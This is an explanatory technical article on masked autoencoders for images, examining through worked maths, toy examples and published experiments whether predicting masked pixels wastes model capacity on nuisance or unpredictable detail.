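# Why reconstructing masked pixels can waste model capacity on unpredictable detail in masked autoencoders

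## How a masked autoencoder learns, and the objection to it

A masked autoencoder (MAE) is a neural network that learns about images by predicting their missing pixels. During training, a program removes most of each image, and the network predicts the removed pixels from the rest. This is called self-supervised learning, because the removed pixels serve as the correct answers and nobody has to label the images. He, Chen and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced the method in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021). They borrowed the idea from language models such as BERT, which learn by predicting words missing from a text.

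The restored pictures are a by-product. Researchers want the part of the network that turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers that a later system can use to name the object in a photograph or trace its outline. MAE features serve these purposes well, and in the 2021 experiments they improved steadily as the networks grew. But critics persistently object that much of the detail in a hidden region is either useless for recognition or impossible to predict. A network has a limited number of features and layers, and using them to model such detail leaves less capacity for representing objects and scenes.

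### Training on hidden patches

To train on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the program cuts it into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels on a side. Each patch contains 768 numbers, three colour values for each of its 256 pixels. The program then removes 147 patches at random, or 75% of them, a share called the masking ratio. BERT typically hides 15% of a text. Kaiming He and colleagues chose a much higher ratio because images are repetitive, so a network can fill in a single missing patch by extending the lines and colours around it, without recognising much of what the picture shows.

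The 49 surviving patches go into the encoder, a Vision Transformer (ViT). A ViT handles an image as a sequence of patches and computes each patch's features partly from the features of all the others. Each patch enters as a vector, together with a code for its position, and passes through a stack of layers called blocks. ViT-Large, the size that He and colleagues used for most of their experiments, has 24 blocks and outputs 1,024 numbers for each patch.

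After the encoder has processed the visible patches, the program inserts a placeholder, called the mask token, for each missing patch. The mask token is one learned vector shared by all missing patches, and the program adds a code for each patch's position to it. A second, much smaller transformer, the decoder, takes the 49 encoded patches and the 147 placeholders and outputs 768 predicted pixel values for every position. The default decoder has eight blocks, each 512 numbers wide, and needs less than a tenth of the encoder's computation per patch.

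Training then lowers the mean squared error on the hidden patches:

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{768}\,\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ holds the 768 true pixel values of patch $i$, and $\hat{x}_i$ holds the predicted ones. The sum leaves out the visible patches because including them lowered accuracy by about half a point when He and colleagues tried it. Training on this error adjusts the encoder and decoder together, and the program draws a new mask each time it returns to an image. The standard runs go through the roughly 1.3 million training images in ImageNet-1K 800 times. ImageNet-1K sorts its photographs into 1,000 categories, but this stage of training doesn't use them.

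When training ends, researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder, which from then on receives whole images with nothing hidden.

### What a hidden patch contains

In a photo of a dog standing on gravel, one masked patch might cover the lower part of a foreleg and the ground beside it. The visible patches show the dog's head, its back and some of its other legs. A network that has learned how dogs are built can predict that the masked patch contains a leg, about how thick the leg is and which way it points. Learning to predict this means learning something about dogs that also helps the network recognise them.

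The visible gravel can also be used to predict the hidden gravel's average grey, its coarseness, and the way the light falls off towards one side. Getting these right lowers the network's error but does not help with later identifying the dog's breed. This is nuisance detail, variation that can be predicted from the visible patches but does not help the later task.

The visible patches don't determine where each pebble lies, how dark it is, or which way each hair on the leg points, so these details are unpredictable. Under squared error, the network's best output is an average, which is why MAE reconstructions of such areas look blurred.

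The boundaries between the three kinds depend on the task and the mask. Gravel is a nuisance when sorting dogs by breed but essential to a robot deciding where to put its feet. A pebble only partly covered by the mask is partly predictable. Unpredictable content can also be important. A ball completely hidden by the mask would matter to any description of the scene, but no method could infer it from the rest of the picture, whether it predicted pixels or anything else.

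Nuisance detail and unpredictable detail also affect the encoder differently. Unpredictable detail adds loss that no network can remove, so in principle an encoder gains nothing by devoting features to it. Nuisance detail competes with the dog for capacity because representing it lowers the loss. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026), a theoretical study of masked autoencoders, derives a version of this for a simplified linear model. Ordinary reconstruction, where the network reproduces an input it receives in full, rewards tracking the total variance, including noise. Masked prediction rewards tracking correlations between parts of the input, so it doesn't reward encoding noise confined to a single part.

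### How researchers judge the features

Researchers usually evaluate the learned features with linear probing or fine-tuning. In linear probing, they freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier on its features, so the score depends on how well the features already separate the categories. In fine-tuning, they continue training the whole encoder on the later task with labelled images, using the learned features as a starting point.

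A change that lowers a model's linear-probing accuracy can leave its fine-tuned accuracy almost unchanged. He and colleagues' standard ViT-Large scored 73.5% on ImageNet-1K under linear probing and 84.9% after fine-tuning. When they cut the decoder from eight blocks to one, the linear score fell to 65.5%, but the fine-tuned score fell only to 84.8%. They attribute this to the last layers of an autoencoder specialising in reconstruction. If the decoder is shallow, the encoder's last layers have to do some of that specialised work, which makes their features less useful to a linear classifier. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers to recognition.

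A linear classifier can also miss information that the features encode nonlinearly. He and colleagues tested for this by retraining only the last of the encoder's 24 blocks, which raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. They ran the same test on MoCo v3, a contrastive method, which learns to distinguish altered copies of one image from other images. MoCo v3 scored higher with a linear classifier, but the MAE scored higher once at least one block was retrained, and it led by 2.6 points with four. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) reported the same effect earlier, in speech, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They trained a network on speech and identified the spoken sounds from its features with 64.6% accuracy using a linear classifier, and 72.5% using a classifier with one hidden layer.

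Fine-tuning has the opposite problem. The same ViT-Large reaches 82.5% when researchers train it from scratch on the labels, so most of the accuracy comes from them, which leaves little room for pre-training methods to differ in their results. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this criticism in *Improving Pixel-based MIM by Reducing Wasted Modeling Capability*, and suggest that a large labelled dataset drawn from the same source as the pre-training images can hide real differences in quality. A compromise is to freeze the encoder and train a small non-linear network on top. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) do this for a video model in *V-JEPA 2*, using a four-layer probe with attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information across patches.

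A low linear score for an MAE may mean, as the objection claims, that the encoder wasted capacity on gravel and never represented the dog well. It may also mean that the encoder represented the dog in a form that a linear classifier cannot read, which is not waste.

### Where the objection comes from

The objection predates masked autoencoders by several years. In 2018 van den Oord and colleagues wrote that models which reconstruct every detail of their input "waste capacity". They argued that an image may hold thousands of bits of information, while a label assigning it to one of 1,024 categories holds ten.

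*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, the early 2021 paper behind OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, gives the same worry as a reason for not training directly on pixels, since much of the model's capacity "would be spent capturing high-frequency details". High-frequency details are changes in brightness over a few pixels, as in texture and sharp edges, as opposed to the broad shapes by which people recognise things.

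A few months later, Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to masked images in *BEiT*. They wrote that predicting the raw pixels of hidden patches "tends to waste modeling capability" on short-range dependencies and high-frequency details, so they had the network predict a code for each patch from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192 visual tokens instead. *BEiT* cited the DALL-E paper in support, but that paper's remark was about a different objective, the likelihood of pixels in a generator, so applying it to masked prediction relied partly on analogy. Kaiming He and colleagues published the MAE that November and disputed the claim with experiments. With their design, predicting tokens had no significant advantage over predicting pixels normalised patch by patch.

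Short-range dependencies are by definition predictable from nearby pixels. Where a hidden patch borders a visible one, the continuing edge or gradient is among the easiest things to fill in. This form of the objection is therefore mostly about nuisance detail.

Liu and colleagues gave the objection its most explicit experimental support. They wrote that pixel-based methods "waste a significant amount of modeling capability" that could go to "low-frequency semantics". The original MAE passes only the output of the encoder's last layer to the decoder. They instead passed a weighted mixture of the outputs of all the encoder's layers, with the weights learned during training. As training went on, the weight shifted towards the early layers, and a frequency analysis showed that those layers carry far more high-frequency content than the deep ones. When they tried the mixture on a network that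 predicts the features of an image-text model and on one that predicts category labels, the weight of the last layer stayed well above that of the early ones.

This is good evidence that predicting pixels calls for low-level detail in a way that predicting semantic targets does not. It is weaker evidence of waste, because the weights show what helps the decoder, not how much knowledge of objects the encoder lost by supplying it. As evidence of that loss, Liu and colleagues cite the MAE's low linear-probing accuracy, which has the ambiguity described above.

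Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against predicting the world in full detail. Meta AI's preview of his proposal, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), gives two reasons: the world "is not entirely predictable", and many details of a situation "are irrelevant to the task at hand". For example, a driver has to anticipate the other cars but doesn't need to know the position of each leaf on the roadside trees.

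His remedy is latent prediction, now the main rival to the MAE, in which the network predicts a representation of the hidden region instead of its pixels. LeCun calls the design a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), and researchers at Meta AI and several universities built the image version, I-JEPA, in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023). An encoder processes the visible part of the image, and a small predictor uses the resulting features to estimate those of the hidden blocks. The prediction targets come from a target encoder, a slowly updated average of the trained encoder, which receives the whole image. Because the targets are themselves learned, they can leave out the pebbles, and the predictor is then not penalised for failing to predict their positions. The targets can also leave out too much. Kakati (2026), in *Shared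 Is Not Enough*, found in simulated images that information shared by both views of an image became less readable under masked latent prediction than under two other self-supervised methods.

The I-JEPA researchers wrote that with abstract targets, "unnecessary pixel-level details are potentially eliminated", which should make the features more semantic. They argued that pixel methods yield features of a lower semantic level, which need fine-tuning to perform at their best. They first cited linear probing results, in which a ViT-Huge trained with I-JEPA scored 79.3%, against 77.2% for an MAE of the same size.

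The word "unnecessary" covers both predictable details, such as the shade of the gravel, and unpredictable ones, such as the position of each pebble. Other statements of the objection blur this distinction further. In its announcement of I-JEPA (2023), Meta AI argues that generative methods try to fill in "every bit of missing information" even though the world is unpredictable, and so focus too much on "irrelevant details". Assran and colleagues contrast the predictable aspects of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, with "unpredictable details" such as the exact place of each blade of grass. In lecture slides, LeCun (2025) starts from the premise that the world is "only partially predictable" and describes generative models as predicting every detail, "including irrelevant ones".

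Leaves and blades of grass are both unpredictable and irrelevant, so when they are the examples, an argument about one property seems to cover the other. The average grey of gravel is irrelevant but predictable, so an argument about uncertainty doesn't apply to it. A network that cannot predict the individual pebbles also doesn't necessarily devote features to them. It may output the average grey and leave the remaining error uncorrected.

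## What squared pixel error rewards and what it ignores

A network that predicts the average grey of hidden gravel minimizes its expected squared error. A short calculation shows why, and how the remaining error affects training.

### Splitting the loss in two

Let $v$ stand for the visible patches of an image, $y$ for the true pixel values of one hidden patch, and $f(v)$ for the network's prediction. Many different hidden patches could go with the same visible ones. Their average, pixel by pixel, is the conditional mean, $m(v) = E[y \mid v]$. The prediction error then has two parts, one from the truth to the conditional mean and one from the conditional mean to the prediction:

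$$y - f(v) = \big(y - m(v)\big) + \big(m(v) - f(v)\big)$$

Squaring this and averaging over images gives two squared terms and a cross term:

$$E\lVert y - f(v)\rVert^2 = E\lVert y - m(v)\rVert^2 + E\lVert m(v) - f(v)\rVert^2 + 2E\big[(y - m(v))\cdot(m(v) - f(v))\big]$$

The cross term is zero. Given the visible patches, $m(v) - f(v)$ is a fixed vector, and $y - m(v)$ averages to zero because $m(v)$ is the average of $y$.

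The first term is the irreducible error. It measures how much the hidden patch can vary while the visible patches stay the same, and it does not depend on the network's prediction. The second term is the distance between the prediction and the conditional mean, which is zero only when the two are equal. The conditional mean is therefore the optimal prediction under mean squared error, a fact that *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) uses in a theory that covers masked autoencoders.

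Squared error favours blurry predictions when the hidden content is uncertain. Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to fall on a light pebble, with value 1, or a dark one, with value 0. Guessing either value gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting 0.5 always gives an error of 0.25, even though it is never correct. Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) gave this reason for the blurry results of *Context Encoders*, an early method for learning features by filling in missing image regions. They added an adversarial loss, in which a second network tries to tell real patches from generated ones, and found that it pushed the output towards one particular plausible filling. They used this loss only to produce better-looking pictures, because training diverged when they added it to the network they wanted to learn features with.

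Training changes the network's parameters by following the gradient of the loss. The irreducible error doesn't depend on the parameters, so its gradient is zero. If $J(v)$ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the parameters, the expected gradient of the whole loss is

$$-2\,E\big[J(v)^\top\big(m(v) - f(v)\big)\big]$$

The individual pebbles have dropped out. They make the loss larger, but on average they do not push the parameters in any direction.

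The DALL-E paper's concern about wasted capacity applies to a likelihood objective, which requires more of a network than squared error does. If a hidden patch shows pebbles, a generator trained on likelihood must assign a probability to every possible arrangement of them, and it improves its score by getting the sizes, shadows and spacing right. A network trained on squared error only has to predict the average of those arrangements.

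A high loss is also weak evidence of wasted capacity. An MAE trained on photographs of gravel would end with a higher loss than one trained on photographs of clear sky, regardless of how good its features were. When He and colleagues kept one patch in every four on a regular grid instead of choosing the visible patches at random, the easier task led to a lower loss and sharper reconstructions but worse features. The loss does cause problems for methods that use it to decide what to train on. *Hard Patches Mining for Masked Image Modeling* (2023) describes a method that predicts which patches will be hard to reconstruct and hides more of them as training goes on, on the assumption that hard patches are the informative ones. With pixel targets, patches with more high-frequency content tended to have larger losses, so the hard patches were not necessarily the meaningful ones.

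### An example with three pixels

The decomposition shows that squared error ignores unpredictable detail, but it doesn't show which predictable details a network with limited capacity will learn. A small example illustrates which ones it learns.

Suppose each image has one visible patch and one hidden patch, each with three pixels. The first pixel holds a useful value, which differs between breeds of dog and has variance 1. The second holds a nuisance value, such as the brightness of the ground, with variance 4. The third holds noise, with variance 5. The two patches share the same useful and nuisance values, but each has its own noise. All the values have mean zero and are independent of one another. A linear encoder reads the visible patch and passes a single number to a linear decoder, which uses it to predict the three hidden pixels. The loss is the sum of the three squared errors.

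If the number carries the useful value, the decoder predicts the first pixel correctly and its best output for the other two is zero, so the loss is 4 + 5 = 9. If the number carries the nuisance value, the loss is 1 + 5 = 6. If it carries the visible patch's noise, it doesn't help predict the hidden patch, and the loss is 10, the same as with no code at all. Mixtures don't bring the loss below 6. For example, a number that adds the useful and nuisance values gives a loss of 6.6.

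Unlike a masked autoencoder, an ordinary autoencoder receives the patch it has to rebuild, so it can copy the patch's noise.

| What the single number carries | Loss when predicting a hidden patch | Loss when rebuilding the visible patch |
|---|---|---|
| Useful value (variance 1) | 9 | 9 |
| Nuisance value (variance 4) | 6 | 6 |
| Noise (variance 5) | 10 | 5 |

The columns differ only in the last row. The ordinary autoencoder keeps the noise because most of the variance is there. The masked autoencoder keeps the ground's brightness instead, and neither keeps the value that distinguishes the dogs.

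With a code of two numbers, the masked network keeps both shared values and reaches a loss of 5, which is the irreducible error. The ordinary autoencoder keeps the noise and the nuisance value and reaches a loss of 1, but drops the useful value. A third number would let the ordinary autoencoder rebuild the patch perfectly, but it would not lower the masked network's loss, because that network already encodes everything it can predict.

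In this example, the objection doesn't hold for unpredictable detail. It does hold for nuisance detail, but only when the code is too short to hold everything predictable. If the code has room for both shared values, the nuisance value does no harm, because a linear classifier can give it a weight of zero. The argument about waste therefore depends partly on whether a real encoder, such as ViT-Large with its 1,024 numbers per patch, is short of room.

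Some evidence suggests that the encoder in a masked autoencoder (MAE) does not simply run out of feature dimensions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)*, tracked the effective rank of an MAE's features on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. It fell during training, so the encoder used less and less of its width. They also describe an extreme case in which every image is one patch repeated. One visible patch then identifies the whole image, so an encoder can reach zero loss while all its features lie on a single line. When they added a penalty that pushes the features of unrelated images apart, linear-probing accuracy rose by about 7 points on ImageNet-100, averaged over two encoder sizes, and by about 3 points on ImageNet-1K, while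 fine-tuned accuracy did not fall.

A low effective rank fits poorly with the idea that pixel detail fills the encoder and leaves no room to represent objects. But width is only one kind of capacity. A network also has a limited number of layers, and effective rank doesn't show what those layers compute.

### Why masking removes the reward for a pixel's own variance

The three-pixel example assumes that the network knows the true variances and has unlimited images. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, in *The hidden advantage of mask resampling*, prove a similar contrast for inputs with many pixels and a limited number of images. They build on Balestriero and LeCun's observation that ordinary reconstruction can favour high-variance content over useful content. In their model, pixel $i$ of image $\mu$ is

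$$x_{\mu i} = \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{d}}\,\lambda_\mu u_i + \sqrt{\gamma_i}\,z_{\mu i}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixels, $u$ is a pattern that all images share, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the signal. $\lambda_\mu$ gives the strength of the pattern in image $\mu$, and its sign is the label a later classifier has to find. The second term is noise. Its value $z_{\mu i}$ is drawn anew for every pixel of every image, while the variance $\gamma_i$ differs between pixels but not between images, and averages 1.

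The autoencoder is linear and compresses each image into one number, using the same weights to encode and decode. The unit vector $r$ is the direction of those weights, and $Q$ is proportional to their squared length. Masking hides each pixel independently with probability $\rho$. The prediction for a hidden pixel $i$ is $Q\,r_i$ times the sum of $r_j x_j$ over the visible pixels $j$.

Expanding the squared error gives a term proportional to $-2Q$, which lowers the loss, and a term proportional to $Q^2$, which raises it. The first contains products of the form $r_i r_j x_i x_j$, in which pixel $i$ is hidden and pixel $j$ is visible. For two different pixels, this happens with probability $\rho(1-\rho)$. For a pixel paired with itself it never happens, because no pixel is both hidden and visible. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, whose diagonal holds each pixel's own variance, the rewards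 for choosing direction $r$ are

$$\text{unmasked: } r^\top \Sigma\, r \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\, r^\top(\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\, r$$

A very noisy pixel adds a lot to total variance but nothing to the covariance between different pixels.

For the six pixels in the example's two patches, the unmasked reward is 2 for the useful value, 8 for the nuisance value and 5 for the noise in one patch. The masked rewards, omitting a common factor, are 1, 4 and 0. So an ordinary autoencoder that sees both patches would also gain most from encoding the nuisance value, because that value appears in both. Under ordinary reconstruction, noise earns the largest reward only where a single pixel's own variance exceeds the shared content's variance summed over all the pixels.

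Masking therefore helps only if the noise is uneven across pixels. If every pixel is equally noisy, the noise adds the same amount to the unmasked reward in every direction, so it doesn't change which direction has the highest reward. The linear masked autoencoder and the ordinary one should then need the same number of images to start finding the pattern $u$.

Theorem 3.1 covers the uneven case. It assumes linear networks, Gaussian $u$ and $\lambda$, and a loss averaged exactly over all possible masks. The signal strength, the masking ratio and the number of images per pixel, $\alpha = n/d$, stay fixed as the numbers of images and pixels grow. The noise variances must average 1, stay above some positive floor and have a finite second moment. Under these assumptions, if $\alpha$ is above some finite threshold, every global minimum of the masked loss points partly along $u$ with probability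 approaching one, meaning that its squared cosine with $u$ stays above a fixed positive number.

Ordinary linear reconstruction is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance. Its squared cosine with $u$ tends to zero at every fixed $\alpha$, under either of two further conditions. One is that the noise variances have no upper bound. The other applies when they have an upper bound $\gamma_+$, and requires

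$$\beta\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{\gamma_+ - \gamma}\right] < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad E\!\left[\frac{\gamma^2}{(\gamma_+ - \gamma)^2}\right] = \infty$$

The first inequality keeps the signal from standing out above the noisiest pixels. The second governs how the variances thin out towards the bound.

The theorem guarantees recovery with enough images, but it does not give the smallest number needed. In one worked case, with $\beta = 1$, noise variances between 0.25 and 2.5 and half of the pixels hidden, the proof requires 30,000 images per pixel and guarantees a squared cosine of only 1/3072. The same paper uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics whose predictions agree with the paper's simulations. For the same noise, this method predicts that recovery begins at fewer than 1.3 images per pixel once the masking ratio exceeds about 64%.

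PCA does find the pattern, given enough images, if a fixed share of the pixels all have the maximum variance. Variants of PCA that correct for uneven noise also find it, although the masked autoencoder aligned with the pattern better than two such variants in the simulations.

Results from real networks fit the theory but aren't a close test of it. Zhang and colleagues report that linear-probing accuracy on ImageNet-100 drops from 61.2% to 17.4% when an MAE trains without masks. The encoder in a comparison like this may have no bottleneck. ViT-Base, for instance, has 768 numbers per patch, as many as the patch has pixel values. Without masks, such a network can pass each patch through almost unchanged, keeping both signal and noise. The drop shows that masking matters a great deal, but it may have more to do with copying than with variance.

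The theorem also leaves out two features of real images. The first is that real texture is correlated across neighbouring pixels, while the noise in the model is independent from pixel to pixel. Texture therefore adds off-diagonal entries to $\Sigma$, which masked prediction rewards. Hiding whole patches removes part of this reward, because two pixels in the same patch are always hidden together and, by the same argument, their covariance drops out. Masked prediction then rewards grain finer than a patch only near the borders between patches, but it fully rewards the average grey of the gravel and the fall of light across it, which extend over many patches.

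The second omission, which matters more for the objection, is that the model contains only one pattern that pixels share, and that pattern is the useful one. The independent noise that Medina Moreira and colleagues call "nuisance" corresponds to the pebbles, not to the predictable grey. If the images also shared a second, stronger pattern unrelated to the label, the masked reward would be larger for that pattern, just as masked prediction keeps the brightness of the ground in the three-pixel example. The theorem is good evidence that masked prediction can avoid using capacity on noise, but it doesn't show whether masked prediction avoids using capacity on predictable, unneeded detail.

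### What unpredictable detail can still cost

Even when its expected gradient is zero, unpredictable detail could still slow training, make the visible patches harder to interpret, or lead the network to memorise its training images.

The gradient from a single image contains the pebbles even though the average gradient does not. With $\varepsilon = y - m(v)$ for the unpredictable part of the hidden patch, it is

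$$-2\,J(v)^\top\big(m(v) - f(v) + \varepsilon\big)$$

For given visible patches, the pebbles add a variance of $4\,J(v)^\top \operatorname{Cov}(y \mid v)\,J(v)$ to this gradient, even when the network already predicts the conditional mean exactly. Averaging over a batch of independent images divides this variance by the number of images, so the effect may be small at the standard MAE batch size of 4,096. But a less noisy target would allow smaller batches or faster learning.

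Researchers have studied this kind of noise for text. *Improving Self-supervised Pre-training via a Fully-Explored Masked Language Model* (2020) splits the gradient variance of a masked language model into parts due to the choice of masks and the choice of sentences. *Bringing Stability to Diffusion* (2025) does something similar for masked diffusion models, which generate data by filling in masked tokens step by step, and concludes that their noisier updates slow convergence. Neither decomposition isolates the variance caused by content that the context doesn't determine, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for pixel MAEs.

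The indirect evidence is ambiguous. He and colleagues found that an MAE's linear-probing accuracy was still rising after 1,600 passes through the data, while MoCo v3's levelled off after 300. Noisy gradients could explain the difference, but so could the amount of each image the encoder sees. They point out that the MAE encoder receives only a quarter of each image per pass, while a contrastive encoder receives at least two full views.

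Visible patches also contain unpredictable detail, which the encoder has to filter out to keep what helps the prediction. In the three-pixel example, suppose the encoder's single number mixes the visible noise and the nuisance value in equal parts. The loss then rises from 6 to about 8.2. Masked prediction therefore penalises an encoder for including noise in the code, rather than just not rewarding it. In the linear theory, the same penalty appears in the term proportional to $Q^2$, which grows with the noise in the pixels the encoder uses.

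The theory also predicts that noisier input requires more images. When all pixels are equally noisy, the network should begin to find the pattern at $1/\beta^2$ images per pixel, so halving the strength of the signal relative to the noise quadruples the images needed. An ideal statistical method that knew the noise levels in advance would need the same number to begin finding the pattern, so this requirement comes from the data and not from the pixel loss.

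Noise confined to a few pixels can do almost no harm. In one calculated case, about 3% of the pixels had a variance of 5 and the rest a variance of about 0.9, with 95% of the pixels hidden. The network responded 1.9 times as strongly to the pattern in the clean pixels as in the noisy ones, without labels marking which pixels were noisy. It needed 0.438 images per pixel, compared with 0.444 when every pixel was equally noisy. These numbers come from a linear model with one hidden unit, so they don't establish whether a deep encoder would ignore sensor noise or gravel as easily.

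Memorisation is a more serious exception, because the decomposition holds for an average over all possible images, and a training set is finite. Each particular arrangement of visible patches may occur in only one training image, so the network can learn the position of every pebble in that image. The supposedly irreducible error then becomes reducible on the training set, and the gradient does push the network to store those positions.

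Networks can store a great deal of this detail. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) describes masked diffusion models trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When the training set was small, the models accurately rebuilt training images with up to 95% of their tokens masked. The visible 5% could not have determined the rest, so the models must have learned those particular images. Smaller training sets produced more memorised images. These models are generators trained on discrete tokens, so the result does not show how much detail an MAE stores.

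*On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested networks much closer to the MAE. It used SimMIM, which also predicts the raw pixels of hidden patches but has only a linear layer for a decoder. The encoders had 49 million to about 1 billion parameters, and the datasets ranged from a tenth of ImageNet-1K to the 14 million images of ImageNet-22K. On the smaller datasets, including half of ImageNet-1K, the training loss of some large models dropped sharply while their loss on unseen images rose. Their accuracy after fine-tuning also fell.

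With a fifth of ImageNet-1K for pre-training, a model with 655 million parameters reached at best 84.4% accuracy after fine-tuning, while a model less than a third its size reached 84.7%. With the full dataset, the larger model led by 86.3% to 85.9%. Longer pre-training made overfitting worse when data was limited. On a tenth of ImageNet-1K, quadrupling the length of pre-training lowered a 195-million-parameter model's score on ADE20K, a benchmark for labelling every pixel of a scene, from 43.4 to 41.9. On the full dataset, the same extension raised its score from 48.0 to 51.1. The longest runs went through the small dataset about 8,000 times and the full one about 800 times.

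Memorisation can do measurable harm, but at the standard scale of 1.28 million images and 800 passes, it did not stop larger models from improving. The best accuracy rose with every increase in model size, reaching 86.5% for the billion-parameter model. The measurements don't show what the overfitted models memorised. A rising loss on unseen images could mean that a network has stored unpredictable detail, such as individual pebbles, or that it has learned false patterns in the predictable part of the images.

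Memorisation also doesn't always go with worse features. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, compared encoders trained with and without a given image. An image scores high if the encoder trained on it gives much more consistent features to altered copies of it than the other encoder does. In MAEs and other self-supervised methods, a significant fraction of the training images scored high, especially unusual ones, and memorisation in this sense helped on later tasks, including segmentation and tasks with a different kind of image. The score measures how stable the features are, so an encoder could score high on an image without storing its fine pixel detail.

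## Why high-variance image content is learned first

In the three-pixel example, a network that could store only one number kept the brightness of the ground and dropped the value that distinguishes breeds, because the brightness varied more. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that the same tradeoff arises on a much larger scale in real photographs. Their paper is the main formal statement of the objection to pixel reconstruction.

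Balestriero and LeCun claim that reconstruction steers an encoder towards content that accounts for most of the variation in pixels but helps little with recognition, and that the encoder learns the helpful content last. They also claim that networks with equal reconstruction error can differ widely in how useful their features are. In the abstract of their conference poster, they call these faults "wasteful", "ill-conditioned" and "ill-posed".

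### Directions of pixel variance

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. Given a set of such images, PCA first finds the pattern of pixel changes along which they vary most. It then finds the pattern of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and continues until it has 12,288 patterns. Any image is the average image plus a weighted sum of these patterns, which are called principal directions. The directions with the most variance span the top subspace, and those with the least span the bottom subspace. Researchers describe a subspace by the share of the total pixel variance it explains.

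A few directions in pixel space explain most of the variance in photographs. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, report that the first five of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 explain 90% of it. The directions that explain the most variance capture broad patterns, while those that explain the least capture fine detail. In example images from Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Components*, the high-variance directions hold the colours and the low-variance ones hold the edges.

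For the dog on gravel, the top directions would capture how bright the picture is and roughly where its light and dark areas are. The pebbles and the outline of the leg would depend more on the bottom directions. Balestriero and LeCun therefore see capacity as wasted on coarse content, whereas Bao and colleagues saw it as wasted on fine detail.

### The joint loss and the alignment measure

To compare what reconstruction and recognition require of an encoder, Balestriero and LeCun combine them in one loss for a linear network:

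$$\mathcal{L}(V,W,Z) = \lVert W^\top V^\top X - Y\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\lVert Z^\top V^\top X - X\rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $X$ is a training image, and the matching column of $Y$ encodes its label, for example with a 1 in the row for its category and zeros elsewhere. The encoder $V$ turns each image into $K$ features. A linear classifier $W$ predicts the label from these features, and a linear decoder $Z$ rebuilds the image from them. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction counts.

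Theorem 1 gives the encoder that minimises this loss exactly. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the variances along the principal directions (up to a constant factor), and let column $j$ of $U$ hold the strength of direction $j$ in every training image, scaled to length one. The theorem's solution rescales all the directions to equal variance and then keeps the top $K$ eigenvectors of a matrix that simplifies to

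$$H = U^\top Y^\top Y\,U + \lambda D$$

The first term scores directions only by how well they predict the labels, and the second only by their variance. With $\lambda = 0$ the solution is ordinary least-squares classification, and as $\lambda$ grows to infinity it approaches principal component analysis. The best encoder is the same for every $\lambda$ only if the $K$ features that best predict the labels span the same space as the $K$ directions of greatest variance. Balestriero and LeCun write that real datasets never meet this condition.

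They therefore measure the degree of agreement. In the form that their code computes, with $U_{1:k}$ for the first $k$ columns of $U$, the measure is

$$\text{alignment}(k) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top Y\,U_{1:k}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y^\top Y\,U\rVert_F^2}$$

A linear autoencoder with $k$ features keeps the $k$ directions with the highest variance. The measure is the share of the label pattern that a linear classifier could recover from these directions, and it rises from 0 to 1 as $k$ grows.

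Balestriero and LeCun computed the alignment for seven datasets. For images without a background, it was already high when $k$ was about 20% of the number of pixel values. It was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar images but a tenth as many categories. On TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, the alignment rose linearly with $k$ and was complete only when the encoder kept every direction.

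They read the straight line as severe misalignment because an encoder with a tenth of the directions recovers only a tenth of what is available. But the line is straight because every direction adds the same amount, so it doesn't show that useful content is concentrated in the bottom subspace. Directions unrelated to the labels would produce the same line, because the measure is the fit to the training labels, and any extra number per image improves that fit slightly.

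Real encoders are not linear, but Theorem 2 extends the analysis to an encoder flexible enough to assign any features to any image. According to the theorem, the linear analysis holds throughout training if the decoder is linear, and at the start of training for any decoder. The proof covers only the linear-decoder case. An MAE's decoder is a transformer with several blocks, so the theorem covers at most the beginning of its training.

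### Recognising filtered images

Balestriero and LeCun also tested how much each subspace helps with recognition. They projected the training and test images onto either the top or the bottom subspace, then trained a ResNet9, a small convolutional network, to classify the filtered images. On TinyImagenet, the network reached 45% accuracy with the top subspace that explains 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom subspace that explains 20%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the subspaces overlap.) The bottom subspace also gave higher accuracy on their other datasets, with and without data augmentation, except where the images had no background.

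This experiment measures where the information about labels lies. It doesn't use an autoencoder, so the conclusion about reconstruction also depends on the assumption that an autoencoder concentrates on the top subspace.

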